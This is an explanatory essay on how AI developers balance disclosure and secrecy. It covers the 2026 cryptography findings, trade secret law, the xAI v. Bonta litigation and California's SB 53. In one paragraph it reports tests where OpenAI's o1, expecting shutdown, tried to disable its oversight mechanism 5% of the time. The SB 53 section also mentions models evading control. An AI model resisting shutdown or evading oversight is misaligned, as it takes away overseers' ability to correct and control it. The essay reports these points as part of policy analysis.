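# Balancing Disclosure and Secrecy in AI Development: Institutional, Legal and Regulatory Mechanisms

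## The disclosure problem at each stage of AI development

Companies that develop AI models know things about them that outsiders don't, such as where the training data came from, what a model can do, how it fails, and how well the company protects it. Customers, auditors, regulators and the public need some of this information to make sensible decisions. Some of it would do damage if it spread, and this is often the same information that outsiders need. Laws, contracts and institutions determine who can see which information. They may require a company to publish a document, give a regulator a fuller version in confidence, or let in an outside evaluator. They may also protect the company's right to withhold information.

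A case from the first week of December 2026 involves most of the difficulties of disclosure. While testing unreleased models, researchers at two leading US developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the companies' joint statement of 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), they promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

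Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies had announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use, and that these posed no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA also told operators of classified and military networks to remove several encryption methods, but its guidance does not state that anyone has broken them, so readers cannot tell from the list what was discovered. Cryptography protects bank logins, phone calls, Wi-Fi networks and the electricity grid. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) notes that the NSA did not specify which systems the discoveries affect.

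In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) objects that people panic without solid information, and that carrying out a major upgrade in a panic is expensive. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk. The companies can fairly reply that the newer post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics, so a system's owner can move to them without knowing which older method is weak. That helps less when the owner cannot replace everything at once and has to choose where to start.

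Anthropic had treated earlier findings of the same kind differently. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes attacks on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and on a shortened version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in production. A few days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, after first showing them to outside cryptographers and the government. Those results also had no practical consequences for present systems. The cases seem to differ in whether an attacker could use the information against something that people now rely on.

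### What exists at each stage, and who wants it

The same conflict arises, in less dramatic forms, from the first day of a model's development.

| Stage | Information | Who wants it | What its spread could harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Sources, licences, paid human work | Copyright owners, downstream providers, the public | Commercial advantage, personal privacy |
| Training | Design, size, protection of the model | Downstream providers, regulators | Commercial advantage, security against theft |
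| Testing | Dangerous capabilities, strength of safeguards | Regulators, auditors, the public | Public safety, the validity of future tests |
| Internal use | Tasks, access, failures inside the company | Regulators, auditors, employees | Security of internal systems, unreleased products |
| Release | Abilities, limits, permitted uses, known risks | Users, downstream providers | Safeguards, if attackers learn their gaps |
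| After release | Patterns of use, incidents, newly found flaws | Regulators, other developers, affected people | Users' privacy, systems awaiting a repair |

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) argues for more disclosure at these stages. It came from a study that Governor Gavin Newsom asked three academics to lead in September 2024, after he had vetoed an AI safety bill. The report draws on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they told the public. Developers averaged 32% on disclosing how they obtained their data. This information matters to copyright owners, who want to know whether a developer had their consent, and to competitors, who can be shut out by an exclusive licence. Data from the open web may also contain child sexual abuse material, or text that someone planted to corrupt the model.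 A list of sources would answer many of these questions without exposing the personal information in the data.

Training produces the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. Some developers publish their weights. For those that don't, theft is a serious danger, so outsiders have an interest in how well the company guards them. Bommasani and colleagues found it unclear whether leading developers used several known protections, including access controls and insider-threat detection. A company can usually confirm that it uses such a protection without revealing how to defeat it.

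Test results are harder to handle because evidence of a danger can itself be dangerous. A developer can warn the public that its model found a weakness in widely used cryptography, but publishing the transcript of the test would show attackers how to exploit it. Readers who see only the warning have to trust that the testing was sound. Bommasani and colleagues therefore ask developers to disclose information about the testing as well as the result: how long and how deep outside evaluators' access was, whether the developer paid them, and what they were free to disclose. This information would not help an attacker. Publishing the test questions might cause a different problem, since they can end up in the next model's training data and make its score meaningless.

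Before releasing a model, a developer can use it inside the company, where the public may not know about it and there are no customers to notice a fault. Bommasani and colleagues argue that oversight should cover this stage. They cite tests in which OpenAI's o1 model, when led to expect a shutdown, tried to disable its oversight mechanism 5% of the time. They did not think such results showed an immediate risk, and the models are now old. They make a stronger argument by comparison with biology, where biosecurity rules govern work inside a laboratory whether or not anything leaves it.

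Many more people have a claim to information once a model is released. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a training chapter on EU data protection and AI law, gives the example of a hospital that builds a chatbot on a ready-made language model. The supplier is unlikely to disclose the model's full configuration, yet the hospital remains responsible for its patients' data. The EU AI Act addresses this by requiring suppliers of general-purpose models to give downstream providers documentation that covers at least the model's intended tasks, its architecture and number of parameters, the technical means of integrating it, and the type and origin of its data. Developers can also give some users more access to the model than others. When OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, it planned to limit the strongest cybersecurity capabilities to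 trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

After a model is released, others hold much of the useful information about it. Companies that host models for others know how many people download or query them, so Bommasani and colleagues suggest asking those hosts for periodic reports. Developers averaged 15% on disclosing their models' downstream impact, the lowest score of any area in the index. Flaws found at this stage can also affect several companies' models. A technique that bypasses one model's safeguards often works on others, so a researcher who tells only one developer leaves the rest exposed, but telling everyone also gives attackers the technique.

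These readers need different things, and more documentation does not always help. A person harmed by an automated decision wants to know what part the AI played and whether to contest the result. Source code would be useless to most such people, but a regulator may need it, because the regulator has to find the cause of a harm and then decide whether to order a technical fix, order a change in how the organisation works, or conclude that the system cannot be salvaged. Auditors need evidence they can check for themselves. Governments, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, have further uses for information because they also buy AI systems and write policy about them.

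### Six reasons for withholding

Developers tend to give several reasons for secrecy together. These reasons are worth considering separately because each justifies withholding a different amount of information, from different people, for a different length of time.

Commercial secrecy justifies keeping information from competitors, but not from a regulator that cannot use or leak it. The security of models and systems justifies withholding the details of a flaw until someone has repaired it, but usually not afterward. Dangerous knowledge, such as a method for making a weapon, has no comparable point at which it becomes safe to release, and every additional reader adds some risk, even if that reader is an official. Personal privacy justifies less secrecy than it might seem to, because removing names or publishing only totals will often protect it. National security differs from these other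 reasons because the government may itself be requesting the secrecy, which makes it a poor judge of whether the secrecy is necessary.

The remaining reason for secrecy is embarrassment. No company admits to it openly, so companies cite one of the other reasons, which they may also sincerely hold. After Anthropic withheld a model from public release on safety grounds, Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, complained that the company had given no false-positive rates and no comparison with existing security tools. AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* quotes her view that the decision served the company's image while preventing independent experts from checking its claims. She may be right about the effect even if the danger was real. In the cryptography case, the companies had obvious reasons to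 hide their methods, but it is less clear why they would hide the exact dates of discovery. Doing so might deny adversaries a clue about the pace of progress, but it also prevents anyone from checking the companies' claim to have acted promptly.

### What trade secret law protects

Of the six reasons, commercial secrecy has the most developed body of law. The US definition of a trade secret, in the official text on GovInfo, covers nearly every kind of business, scientific and technical information, provided that the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and that it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out. The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 has a very similar test. No office examines or grants trade secrets. A company gets one by keeping valuable information secret, and its claim may go untested until somebody disputes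 it.

The definitions of a trade secret easily cover training methods, but they are broad enough that a company could also try to claim a bad safety result. That claim is less certain, because the result's "value" to the company may consist only in customers not hearing of it. The preamble to the European Union's directive gives the claim some support, because it counts harm to "business or financial interests" as a sign of commercial value.

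Trade secret law forbids misappropriation, which means theft, or use or disclosure in breach of a duty. Under the US statute, which the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) reproduces, an owner can sue, and a thief can face up to ten years in prison, or fifteen for stealing on behalf of a foreign government. The statute does not prohibit any "otherwise lawful activity" by a federal, state or local government body. It also gives immunity to individuals who disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, or who include it in a court filing under seal.

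The European Union's directive is more explicit. It leaves intact any rule that requires companies to disclose trade secrets to the public or to authorities for reasons of public interest, and treats disclosure as lawful whenever EU or national law requires or allows it. Officials who receive a secret this way are still bound by their own duties of confidence. The directive also gives a defence to anyone who reveals wrongdoing to protect the general public interest. Unlike the American immunity, this defence is not limited to disclosures made to an official, a lawyer or a court.

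Trade secret status does not by itself exempt a company from a law that requires disclosure. In the United States, however, the Constitution may require the government to compensate the company. Congress amended the federal pesticide law in 1978 to authorise publication of health, safety and environmental data, even where this would reveal trade secrets. Monsanto, a chemical company, challenged the law. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that disclosure could amount to a taking of property, which requires compensation, for certain data the company had submitted between October 1972 and September 1978, when the statute promised confidentiality. Companies that submitted data after the amendment knew the terms. A legislature that wants AI developers to publish information would therefore be wise to put the requirement in law before collecting it.

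### Values in conflict, and the four choices

Bommasani and colleagues list five values that people often set against transparency: privacy, security, intellectual property, free expression and innovation. They doubt that the conflict is as sharp as it looks, because they "strongly believe" that AI companies have not reached what economists call the Pareto frontier, the point where more of one good thing must mean less of another. If so, the public could learn more with little or no loss to the other values.

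They support this claim by considering each value in turn. Most of the information they want disclosed is not personal. General descriptions of a risk do not endanger security, especially when other models have already shown the same risk. Companies can publish facts that competitors already know and give sensitive commercial information to a government that stores it safely. US courts are more likely to uphold a duty to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information against a free-expression challenge if the duty is not too burdensome. As for innovation, companies already produce much of the material for their own use, so sharing it takes little extra work.

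This argument is persuasive for most information. An industry that scores 15% or 32% on basic questions probably has some harmless facts left to share, although any particular omission might not be harmless. The argument is weakest for specific vulnerabilities, where Bommasani and colleagues recommend notifying those who can fix the problem before telling everyone else. Few people need to be notified of a flaw in one company's software, but a flaw in the internet's cryptography would mean notifying a large part of the world's businesses and governments, and a warning that specific would not stay private for long among so many people.

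Bommasani and colleagues also address the opposite complaint, that transparency achieves too little. Critics use the term "transparency washing" for cases where a company publishes a great deal but changes nothing. In response, the paper recommends publishing for readers who will act on the information, and having a plan for using it. Because journalists, academics and citizens are often the first to spot a harm, the paper often favors putting the public first, but it accepts that some material should go only to an agency or a credible auditor.

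Any arrangement for sharing information about AI has to specify what the developer discloses, to whom, when, and under what duty of confidence. In the cryptography case, the government received the findings early, and the public later learned only that weaknesses existed. Changing one of these terms can make up for a restriction on another. A regulator might accept a heavily redacted public document if it can read the original, and a developer might show an auditor more if the auditor has to wait before publishing. Late disclosure can undermine the other terms, since even a complete and candid report is of little use if it arrives a year after people needed it.

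Five positions compete over how to make these choices, and they disagree mainly about who should receive the information:

1. Developers should decide for themselves what to reveal, since they know their models best and can adjust faster than a legislature.
2. The law should make developers publish their safety practices and test results with only limited redactions, as California's SB 53 broadly does.
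3. Developers should give sensitive information to governments in confidence, under rules like those by which the EU AI Act binds regulators to secrecy.
4. Independent auditors and vetted researchers should examine the models and the internal evidence, then report what they find.
5. Courts and whistleblowers should bring out what companies conceal, through orders to produce evidence and legal protection for employees who speak up.

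## The case for leaving disclosure to developers

A developer that withholds information can still publish it later, but publication can't be undone because other people will have copies. This is probably the best reason to let developers decide for themselves what to disclose. If a legislature wrongly demands the details of a test, an attacker may have them for good, which is much worse than the public learning them late because a company wrongly withheld them.

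Developers are also well placed to tell which details are dangerous. The people who ran a test know which lines of the transcript would help somebody build a weapon, whereas the drafters of a statute have to choose categories, such as "test results" or "sources of data", long before anyone runs the test. Anthropic made a related argument against rigid government standards in July 2025, saying that methods of evaluating models go out of date within months.

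*Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) makes the commercial argument at greatest length. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, filed the motion against a California disclosure law. It argues that companies won't spend heavily on new products if they can't protect the methods behind them. A model's quality depends on its data, so developers pay to find sources that their rivals don't use. Once those sources are public, a rival can use them without paying for the search. xAI also argues that customers gain little from disclosure because they judge a model by how well it performs.

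In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons for withholding the model's size, architecture, hardware, training method and data. It also planned to show further details to outsiders of its choosing, who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

Few developers argue that disclosure should be left entirely to them. Anthropic's objection to rigid standards came in a proposal for a federal transparency law. xAI goes further than most. In Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at an advocacy group opposing xAI, suggests that the company may not want any government disclosure requirements for AI. In its motion, xAI challenges only one statute, although parts of its reasoning would apply to many others.

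One objection to leaving disclosure to developers is that the company that knows most about a model also has the most to lose from being open about it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built* makes this objection, arguing that the builders of these systems shouldn't decide what the public gets to know about them. A developer's expertise makes it a good judge of which details are dangerous, but gives it no reason to publish the embarrassing ones. Developers have made promises about disclosure, so we can partly check whether they publish such details anyway.

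### What developers have promised

The main promise is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four more joined later. The signatories agreed to assess the severe risks of their most capable models, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and publish a safety framework explaining both before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

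They also agreed to be open with the public about how they carry out these commitments, but a company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". It should still share the more detailed material with trusted actors, including its home government, "as appropriate".

This rule is sensible, but only the company applies it. The company weighs its own commercial loss against the benefit to society, picks the trusted actors and decides what is appropriate. The commitments don't require it to say when it has used the exception, so a reader of a short framework can't tell whether the company withheld a dangerous detail or never did the work.

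The second scheme has more structure. In October 2023 the G7 governments agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of the Hiroshima Process. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, turned the code into a questionnaire in February 2025. The questions cover how an organisation identifies and manages risks, protects its systems, reports on its models, handles incidents, labels AI-generated content and funds safety research. The OECD publishes the answers side by side but does not audit them. Because everyone answers the same questions, gaps are easier to see than in documents that companies design for themselves.

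About twenty organisations reported in the first round, in spring 2025. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and a large group of Japanese companies. Meta and xAI did not take part. The scheme asks for yearly updates, but an organisation that stops sending them faces no penalty.

Compliance with the Seoul commitments was patchy. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks. xAI had released only a draft by the deadline. It promised a revised version within three months but took about six. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public that March and published the model card, a summary of tests and limits, about three weeks later. Google said the first release had been experimental. Sixty British parliamentarians called the delay a breach of the commitments.

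These lapses don't seem to have hidden anything terrible, and most of the largest developers did publish something. But a three-week delay leaves people without the information while they are deciding whether to use a new model, and the company itself had decided that its promise didn't cover an experimental release. Legislators concluded that some of these promises should be law, and developers then had to decide whether to comply or sue.

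### xAI v. Bonta

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. xAI sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. The next day it posted a brief summary that it said revealed no secrets. In January it asked a federal court to suspend enforcement while the case continued. Hattingh (2026) points out in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that Anthropic and OpenAI had already posted their own summaries.

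xAI's first objection is that the law takes its trade secrets without the compensation that the Fifth Amendment requires. It argues that California would be doing so in two ways.

xAI's more ambitious claim is that the law is a taking in itself, or "per se". Courts usually reserve this label for cases where the government seizes or occupies property, or where, as Lawfare explains, a regulation removes "all economically beneficial use" of it. xAI argues that a trade secret consists of the right to keep others out. Because publication ends that right, the argument goes, the owner has nothing left and the state must pay, no matter how useful the information is to the public.

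Hattingh knows of nobody who has won this argument for a trade secret. The argument fits trade secrets awkwardly because disclosure destroys the secret rather than transferring it to the state. California can also answer that disclosure is a condition of doing business in the state, which a company is free to refuse. That answer is weaker for past releases, because AB 2013 covers models released since January 2022 and a company cannot undo those releases.

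The more conventional claim is that the law is a "regulatory" taking. To decide this, a court weighs the economic loss, the character of the government's action, and whether the law upset the owner's reasonable, investment-backed expectations. xAI says it began investing in early 2023, a year before legislators introduced the bill. Its claim also has enough support to be taken seriously from *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have exposed the ingredients of each cigarette brand.

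The pesticide case, *Monsanto*, gives xAI only limited help, because the successful part of that claim depended on a statutory promise of confidentiality. The Supreme Court found no reasonable expectation of secrecy for data submitted before the promise existed, partly because the government had long regulated pesticides. xAI had no specific promise from California either. It can argue that it had reason to expect secrecy because AI, unlike pesticides, was barely regulated in 2023. Hattingh draws the opposite conclusion, that nobody investing in such a new industry could reasonably assume that regulation wouldn't follow. Hattingh's reading seems closer to *Monsanto*, but the Supreme Court has not said what companies should expect in an industry that is new and prominent.

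On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction without having to settle this question. His reason on the property claim was that xAI had described its secrets too vaguely. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that xAI conceded in its complaint that many AI companies use overlapping datasets. xAI never alleged that its own datasets were unique, differed much in size from competitors' datasets, or were cleaned in a distinctive way. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) quotes the judge as accepting that, hypothetically, details of datasets "could be trade secrets".

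xAI could therefore revive the claim with a more specific complaint, but it would still have to explain how a summary gives away the secret. In Hattingh's example, a company with a clever rule for filtering data could disclose that it filters its data without revealing the rule. The summaries that Anthropic and OpenAI posted also count against xAI. Both compete with xAI and presumably have secrets of their own, but neither seems to have thought that a summary would destroy them.

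### The free-speech objection

xAI's other main objection is that the First Amendment protects a right not to speak, and that this right extends to facts a speaker would rather keep to itself. Courts do allow many compelled disclosures, such as warnings on products. The outcome depends largely on how closely the court examines the law, and the parties disagree about that.

| Level of scrutiny | What California would have to show | Who favours it |
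|---|---|---|
| Strict | A compelling interest, and a law narrowly tailored to it | xAI |
| Intermediate | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going further than necessary | Judge Bernal |
| Lenient | A reasonable connection to a legitimate interest | California and its supporters |

Courts in Judge Bernal's circuit generally apply strict scrutiny when a law makes a company speak directly to the public instead of reporting to the government, unless the speech is commercial. That rule favoured xAI, but Bernal found that this speech probably was commercial because it tells potential customers about a product. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his example of a customer who wants to know whether medical data went into a model, an interest he did not consider political.

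xAI had also argued that California wanted to influence what its models say, and quoted a passage about biased data. The passage came from a labour federation that supported the bill, and the judge found nothing like it in the statute. He was no more impressed by the claim that consumers couldn't use the information, which he thought "strains credulity". A separate complaint, that the law was too vague to follow, failed for now because a precise list of topics comes after the phrase "high-level summary". xAI had also used the supposedly unclear word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty.

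However, the judge held only that xAI had not yet shown that it was likely to succeed. He saw a "distinct possibility" that it would eventually win on free speech. Evidence at trial might show that the summaries are of little use to consumers, or that California could have achieved its aim with a narrower law.

xAI, which now goes by SpaceXAI, appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. California's reply, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, is that the law serves an important interest in transparency to the public. The company pressed its case for reversal on 18 November 2026, and the court had published no decision by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports.

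The same court's treatment of climate reporting offers a hint. Business groups had challenged two California climate disclosure laws in the lower court, also [under the First Amendment](#).

The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California refused to suspend the state's climate disclosure laws in its *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. In November 2026, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked the requirements on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. If judges treat AI similarly, a law requiring developers to disclose the dates and sources of their data might survive more easily than one requiring them to assess the dangers they pose.

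Transformer reports that a broad free-speech ruling could reach beyond training data and undermine safety disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois. A ruling based on property rights would probably do less damage. Hattingh thinks California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are safer from a takings claim because they concern catastrophic risks and exempt trade secrets. That exemption doesn't answer the speech objection, though, because a company required to publish a risk assessment is compelled to speak even if the assessment contains no secrets.

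Even if the property or speech objection succeeded, it would not establish that developers should make the final decision about disclosure. A state can pay compensation if it loses on property grounds, and may still be able to require a confidential report to an agency if it loses on speech grounds, since such a report intrudes less on what a company tells the public.

### Restraint in the cryptography case

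The best recent example of developers using their discretion well is from December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced the weaknesses they had found but did not publish how they found them. The weaknesses are in the mathematics of the affected methods, so no software update can repair them, and every system that relies on those methods has to move to different ones. If the companies had published how they found the weaknesses, attackers could have used the information until the last bank or hospital finished moving.

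In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI say that, besides telling the government first and withholding their methods, they tightened security around their most capable models and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They are also moving their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, which brings forward several years of work. A company that only wanted attention would have had less reason to take on that expense.

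It is less clear how much of the restraint was voluntary. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the government and the companies had been discussing the problem privately since the summer. The administration asked the companies to pause this line of work, and it is uncertain whether all of them did. In an update of 7 December, Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA had already imposed a shutdown of such research and proposed rules for the future. Whether the developers were asked or ordered to stop, a powerful agency was watching them, so their conduct is weak evidence of what they would do alone.

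The public also can't tell how serious the findings are. VandeHei writes that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. They may still have found real weaknesses. Before the announcement, Schneier (2026) warned in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* that a result can shock cryptographers without breaking the encryption on anyone's traffic. Outsiders would need some of the withheld details to know whether that is the case here.

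Disclosure was also commercially easy in this case, because the flaws were in other people's mathematics and finding them made the companies' models look impressive. A better test of voluntary disclosure would be whether a developer reports a finding that makes its own product look unsafe just before launch.

### Does secrecy protect the flaws?

People who work in computer security have long distrusted arguments for secrecy. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designers who rely on hiding the system itself, called security through obscurity, also hide its mistakes from people who would correct them.

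Many police forces, for example, use a radio standard called TETRA, whose encryption methods stayed secret from the 1990s. In 2023, Dutch researchers who had extracted the methods from a radio revealed that one method cut its 80-bit key down to 32 bits, few enough for an ordinary computer to try every possibility. Secrecy had mainly kept customers from learning that their radios were weak, without keeping determined people out.

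Anthropic and OpenAI accept the general principle that systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Matthew Green, another cryptographer, was enthusiastic in July about AI systems that attack proposed standards in public. In a passage reproduced by Willison (2026), he hoped the attacks would give people real confidence in whatever survived. The timing was good because the world was still choosing its new standards, so a flaw found then would be easy to avoid.

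The security argument, applied to AI developers, is that a company that hides its safety testing loses the help of everyone who could have found errors in it. This seems right for test methods and for the reasoning behind a claim that a model is safe. The argument is less convincing for some of the information developers most want to withhold, because it assumes that someone can fix the flaws disclosure reveals.

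When a researcher finds a flaw in ordinary software, they tell the maker, the maker issues an update, and publishing the flaw then pushes users to install it. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe warned in 2020 that AI researchers should not assume publishing has the same balance of benefits in their field. A developer can retrain a model to resist one way around its safeguards and find that a small variation still works. If it has released the model's weights, it can't update the copies that other people hold. The only defense against a published method for making a biological weapon may be slow work on vaccines and detection.

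Kerckhoffs also assumed that the part which must stay secret is small and easy to change, as when an army replaces a lost key. But a developer whose model weights are stolen can't disable the stolen copy by changing its own, so it has good reason to keep the details of how it guards the weights secret.

AI also weakens the case for secrecy by shortening the time a secret lasts. Two companies separately found weaknesses in deployed cryptography within months of each other, and others could presumably do the same. Withholding a method under those conditions gives defenders time, and how much that helps depends on how they use it.

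None of these differences justifies a developer hiding its own conduct, such as a failure to test a model before release or to follow its published framework. Such failures can be corrected, and outsiders are often the ones who notice them. Yet the exception in the Seoul commitments lets a company withhold these facts as commercially sensitive, and the company itself judges whether the public would benefit from knowing them.

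## The case for publishing with limited redactions

A publication law takes most of the decision about what to publish away from the company. The legislature lists in advance what the company must publish, and the company must explain any redactions. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws for frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

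### Reasons for telling everyone

Once a safety document is published, anyone can examine it without the company's permission, including people no agency would think to hire. A microbiologist may notice that the company's biology test measures the wrong skill, or a reporter may notice that this year's safety threshold is looser than last year's.

Publishing safety documents also lets outsiders examine them even if a regulator is incompetent or unwilling to act. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a federal government that has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. If developers had filed their safety documents only with a federal agency, officials could have stopped reading them without outsiders knowing.

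*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what outsiders could not work out about the federal government's framework for vetting models, which was then unpublished. The list includes which models the framework covered and who had access to it. Without those facts, outsiders cannot judge whether officials treat some developers more leniently than others.

California's lawmakers mainly stress that publication lets people compare developers. In the findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, the California Legislature acknowledges that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but adds that not all of them report in a way that is "consistent and sufficient". SB 53 makes reporting mandatory, including for Meta and xAI, which were free to ignore the OECD's questionnaire.

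A longer-term argument for publishing is that it gives lawmakers evidence for future laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes a dilemma for lawmakers, who may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the claims, an approach that Bommasani and colleagues had called "trust but verify". Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* similarly argues that disclosure lays the groundwork for future policy.

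A publication law can let a company choose its own test and require it to describe that test. This partly answers Anthropic's complaint that government standards go out of date within months. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

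### What SB 53 makes developers publish

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main document is the frontier AI framework, a large developer's written protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The framework has to describe how the company:

- uses recognised standards;
- sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities;
- reduces the risks it finds;
- reviews those precautions before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house;
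- uses outside assessors;
- updates the framework;
- protects unreleased model weights from theft;
- responds to safety incidents;
- makes sure that its own staff carry all this out;
- manages the risks of internal use, including a model getting round its oversight.

"Catastrophic" has a narrow meaning here. It covers only the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A company could therefore comply while publishing nothing about biased decisions or a chatbot's effect on teenagers.

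A large developer must also comply with the framework it publishes. If it breaks its own rules, the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty makes the framework enforceable, but it also gives company lawyers a reason to keep it vague, because a specific promise is easier to break. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so the public may learn of a weaker rule up to a month after the company adopts it.

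The other main document is the transparency report, which every frontier developer must publish by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer need only give its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card, the longer document that many developers already publish with a model, can serve as the report if it contains all the required information.

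Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would be a good test of the timing rule. SB 53 counts a model as deployed once the developer makes it available to a third party for use, but it exempts access given primarily to develop or evaluate the model. Google had called the release experimental, so it could argue that the exemption applied. That argument would be strained for a product open to the general public, though it might have some merit.

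SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their framework. It could apply to a chief executive's interview as well as a system card, but it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Without this ban, a duty to publish would be much less useful, since a company could satisfy it with false reassurances.

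The civil penalties in SB 53 apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish the basic report and tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but the Act sets no fine if it doesn't. Publication reduces reliance on the attorney general because members of the public can find breaches in the published documents and complain about them, but only the attorney general can take a breach to court under the Act.

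A more basic objection is that the law sets no minimum safety standard. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that a company could in effect announce that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks because it considers them unimportant. The paper adds that a company can drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new policy, and that without outside verification the state will probably enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

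The first of these complaints is correct about what the text says. Supporters can answer that few companies would want to sign such an announcement, and that a legislature that saw one would know exactly what to prohibit. This answer assumes that customers, investors or lawmakers read these documents and react. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about verification, because a reader can't tell from a framework whether employees follow it.

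### The redaction clause, step by step

Under section 22757.12(f), a developer may redact material from any document it publishes to comply with these duties. The rules for doing so have four parts.

The first is that a redaction must be "necessary to protect" one of the interests on a fixed list. The Act doesn't define "necessary," but the word's ordinary meaning rules out removing a whole paragraph when a company could protect the secret by deleting one figure.

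The permitted grounds for redaction are protecting the developer's trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, and complying with federal or state law. The list does not include avoiding embarrassment, ordinary commercial confidentiality or a promise of confidentiality to a business partner. Information that a company would merely prefer to keep from its rivals must therefore meet the legal test for a trade secret. The trade secrets must also be the developer's own, so a developer that wanted to hide an outside evaluator's testing method would need to rely on another ground.

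In one respect, SB 53's list is more generous to companies than the Seoul commitments, because it doesn't require weighing commercial harm against the benefit to society. A company may remove a trade secret if the redaction is necessary to protect it, however much the public would gain from reading it.

The published version must also describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, meaning what kind of information is missing and why. A line reading "confidential material removed" does neither. However, the duty applies only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", and the company decides when this exception applies. The exception is sensible when the description would itself reveal the secret. For instance, disclosing that the missing passage concerned an unrepaired flaw in the company's weight storage would encourage thieves.

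Finally, the developer must keep the unredacted information for five years. The clause doesn't say when the five years begin, though the natural reading is that they begin on the date of publication.

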